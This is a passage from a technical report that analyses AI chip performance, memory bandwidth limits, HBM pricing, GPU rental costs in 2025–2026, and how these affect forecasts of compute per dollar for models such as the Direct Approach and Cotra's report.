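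Reading a prompt is different because the chip has all the tokens at the start and can process them together. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the weights still take 21 milliseconds to read, but the arithmetic takes 283 milliseconds. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that this phase, called prefill, resembles training and is often compute-bound, while generation, called decode, is memory-bound. Gholami and colleagues found that on an Intel processor, GPT-2, which generates token by token, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, although the two perform nearly the same number of operations.

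### Batching and 4-bit weights

When a server generates text for a batch of users at once, it reads the weights only once, so the arithmetic grows with the batch while the weight traffic stays constant. Ignoring everything except the weights, the two times are equal when

batch size = peak FLOP/s × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × bandwidth),

which gives 295 requests on the H100 in 8 bits. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number is around 300 on most GPUs.

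Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. Each token uses only some of the weights, but a large batch uses nearly all of them, so Pope multiplies 300 by the ratio of total to active weights. For DeepSeek V3, he uses a ratio of 8 and gets a batch of about 2,400 requests. His own figures of 700 billion total weights and 37 billion active weights imply a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700.

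A server often runs out of memory before it reaches such batch sizes. For each request, it must store a key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens that the attention calculation reads at every step. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cache holds 163,840 numbers per token. At 8 bits per number, a 4,000-token request takes 0.66 billion bytes, so the 10 billion bytes left after loading the weights can hold the caches for only 15 such requests.

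The following table applies the roofline model to this case. It leaves out the small amount of arithmetic in attention and the memory that other software needs, so real servers will perform somewhat worse.

| Storage on one H100 | Requests at once | Time per step (milliseconds) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and cache | 1 | 21 | 47 | 47 | 0.3% |
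| 8-bit weights and cache | 15 | 24 | 42 | 630 | 4.5% |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache | 1 | 11 | 94 | 94 | 0.7% |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache | 68 | 24 | 42 | 2,860 | 20% |
| 4-bit weights and cache | 137 | 24 | 42 | 5,700 | 41% |

Batching multiplies the total output of the 8-bit model by 13 and slows each user down by only about a tenth. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the speed for a single user, because the chip reads half as many bytes. The change also multiplies total output by 4.5, because the freed memory has room for more requests. The H100 lacks 4-bit tensor arithmetic, so it must convert the weights back to a longer format before multiplying, but this adds little time when the tensor cores would otherwise be idle.

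Every full batch in the table takes about 24 milliseconds per step, the time the H100 needs to read its entire memory once. In a longer step, the GPU would only read the same data twice. Pope uses 20 milliseconds as a rule of thumb and finds it holds for many generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Prices for AI services reflect the value of batching. Some companies charge six times as much for a "fast mode" that generates text 2.5 times as fast, and Pope attributes the difference mainly to smaller batches.

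### What the main optimisations save

Smaller key-value caches bring the largest gains in generation. Llama 3.1 70B's 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) share eight sets of keys and values, which makes its cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Without this sharing, each 4,000-token request would need 5.2 billion bytes of cache, and the H100 in the example could serve only one request at once instead of 15. Sparse attention reads only part of the cache for each new token, so it saves bandwidth even when the server stores the whole cache. According to Pope, memory traffic in some of DeepSeek's designs grows with the square root of the text's length.

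A model can also do without most of the cache. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary however long the text is. In NVIDIA's comparison, the model ran up to 5.9 times as fast as other models. The smaller cache probably explains part of that lead, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

Fused attention kernels reduce memory traffic in both training and prefill. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and fusing two kernels lets the second use the first's results before they leave the chip. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so for 8,192 tokens one attention head produces 67 million scores, which take up 134 million bytes in BF16. Without fusion, the chip writes the scores to memory, reads them back to normalise them, writes the normalised scores, and reads those for the last multiplication. On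 an H100, this traffic takes 0.16 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.035 milliseconds.

A fused kernel works through the scores in small tiles that fit on the chip. Normalising a score requires the sum over its whole row, so the kernel keeps a running sum and corrects earlier results as new tiles come in. The kernel therefore moves only about 8 million bytes of inputs and outputs. Attention becomes compute-bound and runs up to 4.7 times as fast. If attention previously took a fifth of the running time, the whole run speeds up by about 19%.

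Another way to save memory in training is to discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory those results use by up to a factor of 5, with 20% more computation. A forecaster should count only the original operations as useful work, because counting the recomputation would make utilisation look higher.

Larger on-chip memory avoids much of the traffic. Reading external memory takes roughly 100 times as much energy as reading on-chip memory, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. The H100's largest on-chip cache holds 50 million bytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the 70-billion-weight model. Groq and Cerebras built chips that used only on-chip memory, but Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew these chips,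 so both companies had to add external memory.

Separate chips for prefill and decode save money because the two phases need different hardware. In the 4,000-token example, prefill needs to read 70 billion bytes in 283 milliseconds, which uses less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth. A prefill chip could therefore use cheaper memory, while a decode chip could have less arithmetic capacity. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a platform that splits the work this way. With separate chips, the prefill chip must send each request's cache to the decode chip, which takes about 13 milliseconds for the example's 0.66 billion bytes over a 400-gigabit-per-second link.

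Ma and Patterson also propose high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips. By their rough figures, one stack would hold 512 billion bytes, compared with 48 billion for a stack of HBM4, at the same read speed. Flash wears out with frequent writes, so it suits weights but not key-value caches. The extra capacity would let a server hold a large model on fewer GPUs. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (2026) points out that this makes the system cheaper only if the GPUs saved cost more than the added flash.

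### How far arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

All these methods matter more if arithmetic speed keeps growing faster than memory bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues found that the peak speed of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years over two decades, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold. Their series starts with a processor from the 1990s, so it includes the change from ordinary processors to GPUs. Ma and Patterson found a smaller gap for NVIDIA's GPUs, whose 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold and memory bandwidth 17-fold between 2012 and 2022.

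Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the ratio of FP16 speed to memory bandwidth in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs grew by 32.5% a year from 2007 to 2025. Much of that growth came from the arrival of tensor cores. By the rough calculation in the section on price records, tensor cores added about 19% a year to the trend in FP16 speed, and without them the ratio would have grown by about 12% a year. In FP32, the ratio on general-purpose cores had stopped rising before tensor cores arrived.

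Recent data-sheet figures show little further growth in a fixed format. Rubin's bandwidth is Pope's approximate value.

| Chip | 16-bit tensor peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100, 80 GB (2020) | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 (2024) | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
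| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | about 20 | about 200 |

The ratio of arithmetic throughput to memory bandwidth nearly doubled between the A100 and the H100 and has since fallen. Ma and Patterson expect the gap between the two to keep widening, while Pope calls the ratio reasonably stable. The data sheets since 2022 support Pope's view for 16-bit arithmetic. With shorter formats, though, the batch needed to keep the tensor cores busy has grown by about half, from 295 on the H100 in 8 bits to about 440 on Rubin with 4-bit weights and 4-bit arithmetic.

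Rubin has six times the H100's bandwidth but only four times its BF16 speed, so a memory-bound task gains more from moving from the H100 to Rubin than the usual measure, 16-bit FLOP/s, suggests. But bandwidth is expensive, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar has grown by only 7.8% a year over the long run.

### The cost of HBM and the memory shortage

Memory has become the most expensive component of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, across chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. The widest ranges it gives for the two dates, 42–62% and 54–73%, overlap. The dies that do the arithmetic stayed at 13–14% of spending.

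Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the cost of the HBM in a B200 at $2,900, or 45% of the production cost. This is based on 192 gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, Epoch AI's central estimate. The production cost is about a fifth of the selling price, so HBM makes up roughly 9% of what a buyer pays.

HBM was becoming more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.35 from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price per gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory, fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025.

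Demand from AI data centres then exceeded the supply of all types of memory. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and expects a further rise of about 270% in 2026, which would make them about six times as high overall. HBM prices responded later because suppliers set them in annual contracts, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains. By early 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), so suppliers could demand much higher HBM prices in the next round of contracts.

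TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 122% in 2027, from 1.67 to 3.70 dollars per gigabit, or from about 13 to 30 dollars per gigabyte (Sean, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, 2026). Part of this increase comes from a shift to HBM4, the newest generation. The price of HBM4 itself will also rise, from 2.05 dollars per gigabit to between 3 and 5.50, according to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). At these prices, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU would cost 6,900 to 12,700 dollars, up from 4,700 in 2026.

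These are forecasts, and earlier ones did not anticipate the change in the market. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected HBM prices to fall in 2026. Two months later, TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) predicted a slight rise for HBM3E, the generation in the B200. The firm's August estimate that memory will take 68% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026, also deserves caution. Since TrendForce expects total capital spending to grow by 50%, the two shares imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by 9%.

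The effect of HBM prices on FLOP per dollar depends on how NVIDIA sets its own prices. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost 2,900 dollars more to make. If NVIDIA added only that amount to a price of 32,000 dollars, the price would rise by 9%. If it kept its profit margin at 80%, the price would rise by 45% and FLOP/s per dollar would fall by almost a third. NVIDIA reportedly plans to raise its server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, according to TrendForce (2026), which is much closer to 9% than to 45%.

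Chip designers can also respond by using less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of 12 for its next chip, Rubin Ultra. A shorter stack costs less and leaves memory for more GPUs, but it costs 10 to 20% more per gigabyte, according to 박's *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (2026).

This change would not affect peak FLOP/s and could raise FLOP per dollar, but it would make the chip worse at generating text. If the H100 in the table above lost a third of its memory but kept its bandwidth, it could serve 27 requests with 4-bit weights instead of 68, and its total output would fall by 40%.

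### Utilisation or a specialisation multiplier?

A forecaster can treat better use of memory as a rise in utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%. The largest possible gain is then 1 divided by the starting utilisation, so it depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Starting utilisation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | 40% | 2.5 |
| Generating text for 15 users, from the table above | 4.5% | 22 |
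| Generating text for one user | 0.3% | about 300 |

The first row is typical of large training runs. Meta, for example, reported 38 to 43% utilisation for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The gain in the last row is larger than the Direct Approach's cap of 250, but it is measured from a server that handles one request at a time, which would be uneconomical for most services. The first row is the relevant one for forecasts of training computation. However, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, includes a lot of text generation, so part of that training starts from a lower utilisation.

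At the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for memory bandwidth and FP16 speed, a memory-bound task with a fixed arithmetic intensity would lose about a quarter of its utilisation every year (1.226 ÷ 1.623 = 0.755). If it started at 35%, it would be below 4% after eight years. Keeping utilisation at 35% in a forecast while peak speed follows this trend therefore means assuming that larger batches, better kernels or smaller caches will make up the difference.

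A forecast can instead include memory gains in a specialisation multiplier, as the Direct Approach does. This is consistent as long as the forecast has no separate utilisation term that also improves. Suppose a new chip has four times the peak speed of the old one, and better use of memory raises utilisation from 35% to 60%. Training then runs 4 × (60 ÷ 35) ≈ 6.9 times as fast.

| Specialisation multiplier | Utilisation | Forecast gain |
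|---|---|---|
| 4, from data sheets | rises from 35% to 60% | 6.9 |
| 6.9, from measured running times | stays at 35% | 6.9 |
| 6.9, from measured running times | rises from 35% to 60% | 11.8 |

The last row counts the memory gain twice and overstates the result by a factor of 1.7.

Short number formats can cause a similar error in forecasts of text generation. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights halves the bytes a chip must read, and on a B300 it also triples the peak speed. A memory-bound task gains only the factor of two, so a forecast that multiplies the two factors would wrongly predict a sixfold gain.

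For training, a utilisation term is safer than a multiplier because utilisation by definition cannot exceed 100%, whereas a modeller has to guess the multiplier's cap. Modellers can also use this limit to check a multiplier. If training starts at 40% utilisation, using memory better can raise performance at most 2.5-fold, so a specialisation gain of 250 would require peak speeds to rise at least 100-fold beyond the baseline trend.

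## What buyers paid for AI chips from 2023 to 2026

A faster chip makes computation cheaper only if its price rises proportionally less than its speed. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, even though the price of NVIDIA's leading GPU rose from about $30,000 to $43,000. In 2026, rents for the same chips rose steeply, so developers who rented got less computation per dollar than a year earlier. A forecast that assumes a fixed chip price leaves out both the higher purchase prices and the higher rents.

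### An average weighted by spending

A list-price record gives a chip that sold 5,000 units as much weight as one that sold a million. Epoch AI's index covers actual purchases instead. For each quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ(TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold),

where Σ means the sum over all chips. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit width of its numbers. Units sold equal spending divided by price, so the top of the fraction is the same as Σ(spending × TPP ÷ price). The result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on each.

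The index covers 24 chips, with the H100 and H200 counted as one:

| Designer | Chips | Price counted |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | A100, A800, H100/H200, H800, H20, GB200, GB300 | what customers pay |
| AMD | MI250X, MI300A, MI300X, MI308X, MI325X, MI350X, MI355X | what customers pay |
| Huawei | Ascend 910B, 910C | what customers pay |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | what customers pay |
| Google | TPU v4i, v4, v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | what Google pays its supplier |
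| Amazon | Trainium2 | what Amazon pays its suppliers |

The GB200 and GB300 are B200 and B300 GPUs in systems, mostly 72-GPU racks, that also contain NVIDIA's own CPUs. They are rated about 10% faster than the standalone versions.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, buyers spent $60.1 billion on these chips. The table shows each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and the last column shows that figure multiplied by the chip's share of spending.

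| Chip | Spending (billion dollars) | Share | Performance per dollar | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.0% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 25.8% | 1.76 | 0.45 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 53.3% | 2.33 | 1.24 |
| Trainium2 | 1.34 | 2.2% | 4.38 | 0.10 |
| TPU v6e | 1.63 | 2.7% | 5.88 | 0.16 |
| Other | 9.00 | 15.0% | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | | 2.32 |

An H100 has a TPP of 1.58e16 bit-operations per second, or 6.1e11 per dollar at a price of $26,000. Multiplying by 2.32 gives the 1.4e12 that Epoch AI reports for the quarter. The TPU v6e has 2.5 times the average performance per dollar, but it hardly affects the result because buyers spent so little on it.

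The weights also limit how much poor sales data can distort the average. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. The old figure would have raised the average for this quarter by less than 2%.

The same calculation for all 12 quarters reproduces the growth rate of 49% a year, but the growth was far from steady. The index rose only 6% between early 2023 and mid-2024, from 0.92 to 0.98. It then grew at roughly 100% a year, reaching 2.27 by the third quarter of 2025, as Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) went from none of the spending to most of it. In the final quarter it grew by just 2 to 3%.

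Performance per dollar was flat at first partly because NVIDIA charged for most of the H100's extra speed. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's TPP but cost 2.5 times as much in 2023, so switching to it improved performance per dollar by only 27%. Export controls also held the average down in 2024. The H100's TPP is almost ten times the limit they set, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. To sell in China, NVIDIA made the H20, which has 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed and cost about 12,000 dollars. The H20 had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and made up a tenth of all spending in late 2024.

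Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. It comes from resampling the quarters, so it reflects uneven growth between quarters but not errors in the prices or the choice of number format. The 12 quarters include one large change of chip generation, and extending the 49% growth rate to 2030 assumes that similar changes continue at the same pace.

### What TPP removes

On most chips, halving the number of bits only doubles the speed, so TPP stays the same and the index excludes most gains from quantisation. A forecaster can therefore add a separate allowance for shorter formats without counting them twice. A developer who trained in 16 bits on H100s in 2023 and in 8 bits two years later could gain up to another factor of two in operations per dollar, which the 49% doesn't include.

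TPP also does not measure memory. Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Performance per dollar in text generation has probably improved faster than the index.

### The GB300's fast 4-bit mode

The GB300, which accounted for more than half of the spending by late 2025, does not follow the pattern of doubling. A table of chip sales that Epoch AI published in January 2026 lists the B200 at 37,000 dollars and the B300 at 43,000, with the same 8-bit speed, 2.53 times the H100's. The B300 should therefore offer less 8-bit performance per dollar. Yet the GB300 scores 2.33 on the index, well above the GB200's 1.76.

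We can work backwards from the index to the speed that Epoch AI must have used. Its price range for the GB300 is 38,000 to 49,000 dollars, with a geometric mean of 43,150. The chip's TPP relative to the H100 is then

2.33 × 43,150 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 3.87,

which is 1.53 times the value implied by its 8-bit speed. That ratio fits a chip whose 4-bit mode is about 3.1 times as fast as its 8-bit mode, since TPP cancels only a factor of two. Epoch AI doesn't state which format it used, but the GB300's 4-bit speed explains the number almost exactly.

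At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would score 1.52. The average for the last quarter of 2025 would fall from 2.32 to 1.89, and refitting the trend gives growth of 40% a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. The index would have stopped growing in the second half of 2025, when buyers moved from the GB200 to the GB300.

The choice depends on the work. The extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic is real for running models, at least when arithmetic is the bottleneck, but it is mostly unproven for training. The one published measurement of a complete 4-bit training process found a speed-up of about 20% over 16 bits. A forecast of training computation should therefore use the 40%, which happens to match the long-run rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

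### What a typical GPU costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that the prices are less exact than they look in the index. Jensen Huang has said that NVIDIA earned 100 billion dollars from 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, an average of 25,000 dollars each, but Epoch AI's analysis of NVIDIA's revenue suggests about 30,000. Press and analyst reports put the H100 in the low to mid-20,000s by 2024. Epoch AI settled on 30,000 dollars for 2023, when H100s were scarce, 28,000 for 2024 and 26,000 for 2025.

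The H100's score in the index rises from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 in late 2025, a gain of 25%, although the chip itself did not change. These price cuts raised the score by 15%, and general inflation raised it by a further 8 or 9%.

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because most buyers purchase whole racks. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. These figures include networking equipment, so Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the chip and adds 10 to 20% for the GB300.

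Huang's statements suggest that even this range may be too high. He put Blackwell sales at 3 million GPUs by October 2025, whereas Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million for the same revenue. If his count and the revenue estimate are both right, the average price was about 15% lower than the model implies, and Blackwell's performance per dollar was 18% higher. That would offset much of the correction for the GB300's 4-bit speed.

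According to Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, which is also 49% a year. If the comparison uses the GB300's 8-bit speed, the gain is 24-fold, or 42% a year.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* makes a similar comparison without TPP. It gives release prices of 5,700 dollars for the P100 and 34,000 dollars for the H100, and says the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar. Since the H100 cost about six times as much, it would be about 100 times as fast. Its TPP is only about 50 times the P100's, since the GB300 has 200 times the P100's TPP and 3.87 times the H100's. The factor of two between these results presumably comes from the switch from 16 to 8 bits.

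The average price of NVIDIA's AI GPUs roughly doubled in under three years because buyers moved to more expensive models, even though the price of any one model stayed flat or fell. In early 2023, when NVIDIA was still selling more A100s than H100s, the average was about 20,000 dollars. It reached 29,000 by the end of that year, almost entirely because customers switched to the H100, and about 41,000 by the end of 2025.

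### NVIDIA's margin

Google's and Amazon's chips look like bargains in the index partly because it counts them at what the two companies pay to procure them. Google designs its TPUs and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make and then adds the seller's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

At Broadcom's estimated margin of 60%, a chip that costs 1,000 dollars to make sells for 2,500. Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's margin on the B200 at about 80%, so the B200 sells for about five times its production cost.

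The next table gives costs and prices per unit of 8-bit speed, where one unit is the speed of one H100. The TPU production costs are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, and the B200's price and speed are for the GB200 version.

| Chip | Production cost (dollars) | Price paid (dollars) | Speed (H100 = 1) | Production cost per H100 | Price per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 1,750 | 4,100 | 0.93 | 1,900 | 4,400 |
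| TPU v7 | 5,050 | 12,000 | 2.33 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| B200 | 6,400 | 37,000 | 2.53 | 2,500 | 14,600 |

Per unit of speed, the B200 costs about 17% more to make than the TPU v7, but its buyers pay nearly three times as much. Most of the TPU's advantage in the index therefore comes from NVIDIA's larger markup. The production costs cover only the chip modules and exclude NVIDIA's and Google's design spending.

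A lower margin could make computation cheaper without any better chip. If NVIDIA accepted a 60% margin instead of 80%, a B200 that costs 6,400 dollars to make would sell for 16,000 dollars instead of 32,000, and performance per dollar would double. At a growth rate of 49% a year, performance per dollar takes 1.7 years to double. A margin cut is a one-time gain, however, and even selling at cost would only reduce the price by a factor of five.

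Competition has put some pressure on prices. AMD's MI355X has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 and costs about 27,500 dollars, a quarter less. According to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, OpenAI cut the total cost of its NVIDIA clusters by roughly 30% just by threatening to buy TPUs. But Blackwell chips still accounted for 79% of all spending in late 2025. Evidently, buyers either value things that TPP does not measure, such as NVIDIA's software and the links between its chips, or could not get enough of the alternatives.

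### TPUs for outside buyers, and Rubin

Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies, so Google's procurement cost no longer describes what every user pays. The AI developer Anthropic wants at least a million of them, according to SemiAnalysis. In the first part of that deal, Broadcom sells Anthropic about 400,000 TPU v7s for about $10 billion, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by Longport. That is about $25,000 each, twice what Google pays, though the price of the chip alone is lower if the total also covers finished racks.

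A TPU v7 scores about 5.0 on the index's scale at a price of 12,000 dollars and 2.4 at 25,000. The lower score is close to the GB300's 2.33 and well above the 1.52 that the GB300 reaches at its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI plans to use the average price across all TPU customers in *AI Chip Sales* once the data include outside sales. If half the chips went to outside customers at 25,000 dollars, the TPU v7's score would fall by 35% with no change in the hardware. This could noticeably affect the overall average, because Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% on the previous quarter.

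NVIDIA's Rubin has no public list price, but it can be compared with the previous year's GB300. Rubin's training speed is 2.3 times the GB300's at 4 bits and 1.6 times at 16 bits. Rubin could therefore cost up to 66,000 dollars and still improve performance per dollar by 49% for buyers who use 4 bits, but only up to 46,000 dollars for those who use 16. At 60,000 dollars, the index would stay above its trend while 16-bit performance per dollar grew by just 15%.

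Rubin's closest rival may be Google's TPU 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in volume in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, claimed the chip matches or surpasses Rubin. He was promoting a product his company sells, and his claim did not cover price.

### Rents in 2026

Many AI developers rent GPUs by the hour, and rents respond to shortages much faster than purchase prices do. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By then, every type of GPU had sold out for customers who wanted to rent without a long contract.

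Prices kept rising. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the computing marketplace Ornn put the H100 at 3.28 dollars an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, and the B200 at 6.75. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, then raised its on-demand rates by 17 to 21% from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late November estimates of 9.52 dollars an hour for a B200 and 10.85 for a B300.

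The last column of the next table converts some of these rents into 16-bit FLOP per dollar at 35% utilisation, as in the earlier H100 example.

| Chip and date | Type of price | Dollars per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025 | one-year contract | 1.70 | 7.3e17 |
| H100, March 2026 | one-year contract | 2.35 | 5.3e17 |
| H100, September 2026 | marketplace | 3.28 | 3.8e17 |
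| B200, September 2026 | marketplace | 6.75 | 4.2e17 |
| B200, November 2026 | implied | 9.52 | 3.0e17 |

On these numbers, someone who rented the newer chip in November 2026 got less than half as much computation per dollar as someone who had signed for an H100 a year earlier. The comparison mixes types of contract, which can make a large difference. In mid-October, the H100 price was $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

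Changes within a single series avoid that problem and show the same trend. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found that rents since January had risen by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Computation per rental dollar therefore fell by 26% on the H100 and 55% on the B200. Even the A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

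Scarcity raised the price of renting computation in 2026 because demand grew even faster than supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Purchase prices seem to have moved much less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives an international price of about 600,000 dollars for a B300 "rack". That is far too little for 72 GPUs, so it probably refers to a server with eight, at 75,000 dollars per GPU. Multiplying a chip price of 43,000 dollars by the usual server markup of 1.64 gives 70,500 dollars, so the B300 had become only slightly more expensive. In China, where export controls prevent its legal sale, the same server reportedly sold for 2.8 million dollars. NVIDIA's marketing describes a rack of 72 GB200s as an investment of 5 million dollars, which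 is well above the estimates for 2025 but may include other equipment.

NVIDIA could have charged much more for its chips during the shortage, and the companies that already owned them collected the difference in rent. A GB200 with its share of servers and networking costs about 75,000 dollars, if the markups reported by Cottier and colleagues still hold. Rented continuously at 9.52 dollars an hour, it would bring in 83,000 dollars a year and pay for itself in about 11 months, before electricity and buildings. An H100 rented at 1.70 dollars an hour in October 2025 would have needed three and a half years.

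Developers therefore faced different prices for the same computation in 2026, depending on whether they bought or rented their chips. The purchase price is the right input for a company that buys, and a shortage may even raise its FLOP per dollar, because old chips stay worth running for longer. The purchase-based index overstated FLOP per dollar by a factor of two or more for companies that rented.

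### From a fixed price to a rising one

The Direct Approach holds the price of a chip fixed at 5,000 dollars. Someone who had predicted the GB300's speed perfectly in 2023, but assumed it would cost the same 30,000 dollars as the H100, would have overestimated the GB300's performance per dollar in 2025 by 43%.

To correct the model, we can replace the constant with

price(t) = 5,000 × (1 + p)^(t − 2023),

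where p is the annual growth in price. In the model's median run, FLOP per dollar grows 30-fold from 2023 to 2030, from 4e17 to 1.2e19. The table shows what remains of that gain with different values of p.

| Growth in price a year | Where the rate comes from | Gain by 2030 | FLOP per dollar in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | the Direct Approach | 30 | 1.2e19 |
| 2% | 470 graphics cards | 26 | 1.0e19 |
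| 14.8% | NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | 11 | 4.6e18 |
| 18% | average NVIDIA AI GPU sold, late 2023 to late 2025 | 9 | 3.8e18 |
| 22.7% | NVIDIA's top GPU of each year | 7 | 2.9e18 |

The price and speed figures have to describe the same chips, and the 14.8% price trend is the one that matches the median run's growth in speed. A gain of 11-fold instead of 30-fold delays the forecast only modestly. Price growth of 14.8% is 0.06 OOM a year, or 0.42 OOM by 2030. Effective computation in the median run grows by about 0.95 OOM a year, so developers would reach a threshold forecast for 2030 about six months late. Once spending stops growing, the same shortfall causes a delay of a full year.

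A temporary shortage has a smaller effect than a persistent trend. If the price of computation doubles once and stays at the higher level, the forecast falls by 0.30 OOM, a delay of about four months that doesn't grow afterwards. If rents fall back when supply catches up, most of that delay disappears.

The model has another weakness that no choice of p can fix. It multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar as though the two were independent. But rents rose in 2026 because many companies were spending more on computation at once, and chip production could not keep pace. In such a market, extra spending partly raises prices instead of buying more FLOP. A forecast that combines rapid budget growth with a price trend from years without such a shortage will overstate the computation those budgets can buy.

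## Limits in other forecasts: Cotra's report, GATE and later models

Cotra's 2020 report and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, both allow FLOP per dollar, measured over a chip's life, to rise to about 1e24. The Direct Approach implies a limit of only 2e21 to 2e22. *GATE*'s limit is this high partly because it includes only the cost of electricity, at a tenth of today's price, and partly because it is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting value is for 16-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the limit falls to about 1e23.

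### A growth rate that already includes specialisation

Cotra started from 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, and set a maximum of 1e24, about six orders of magnitude higher. If that doubling time held, FLOP per dollar would reach the maximum in 2078, but her curve flattens as it approaches the maximum.

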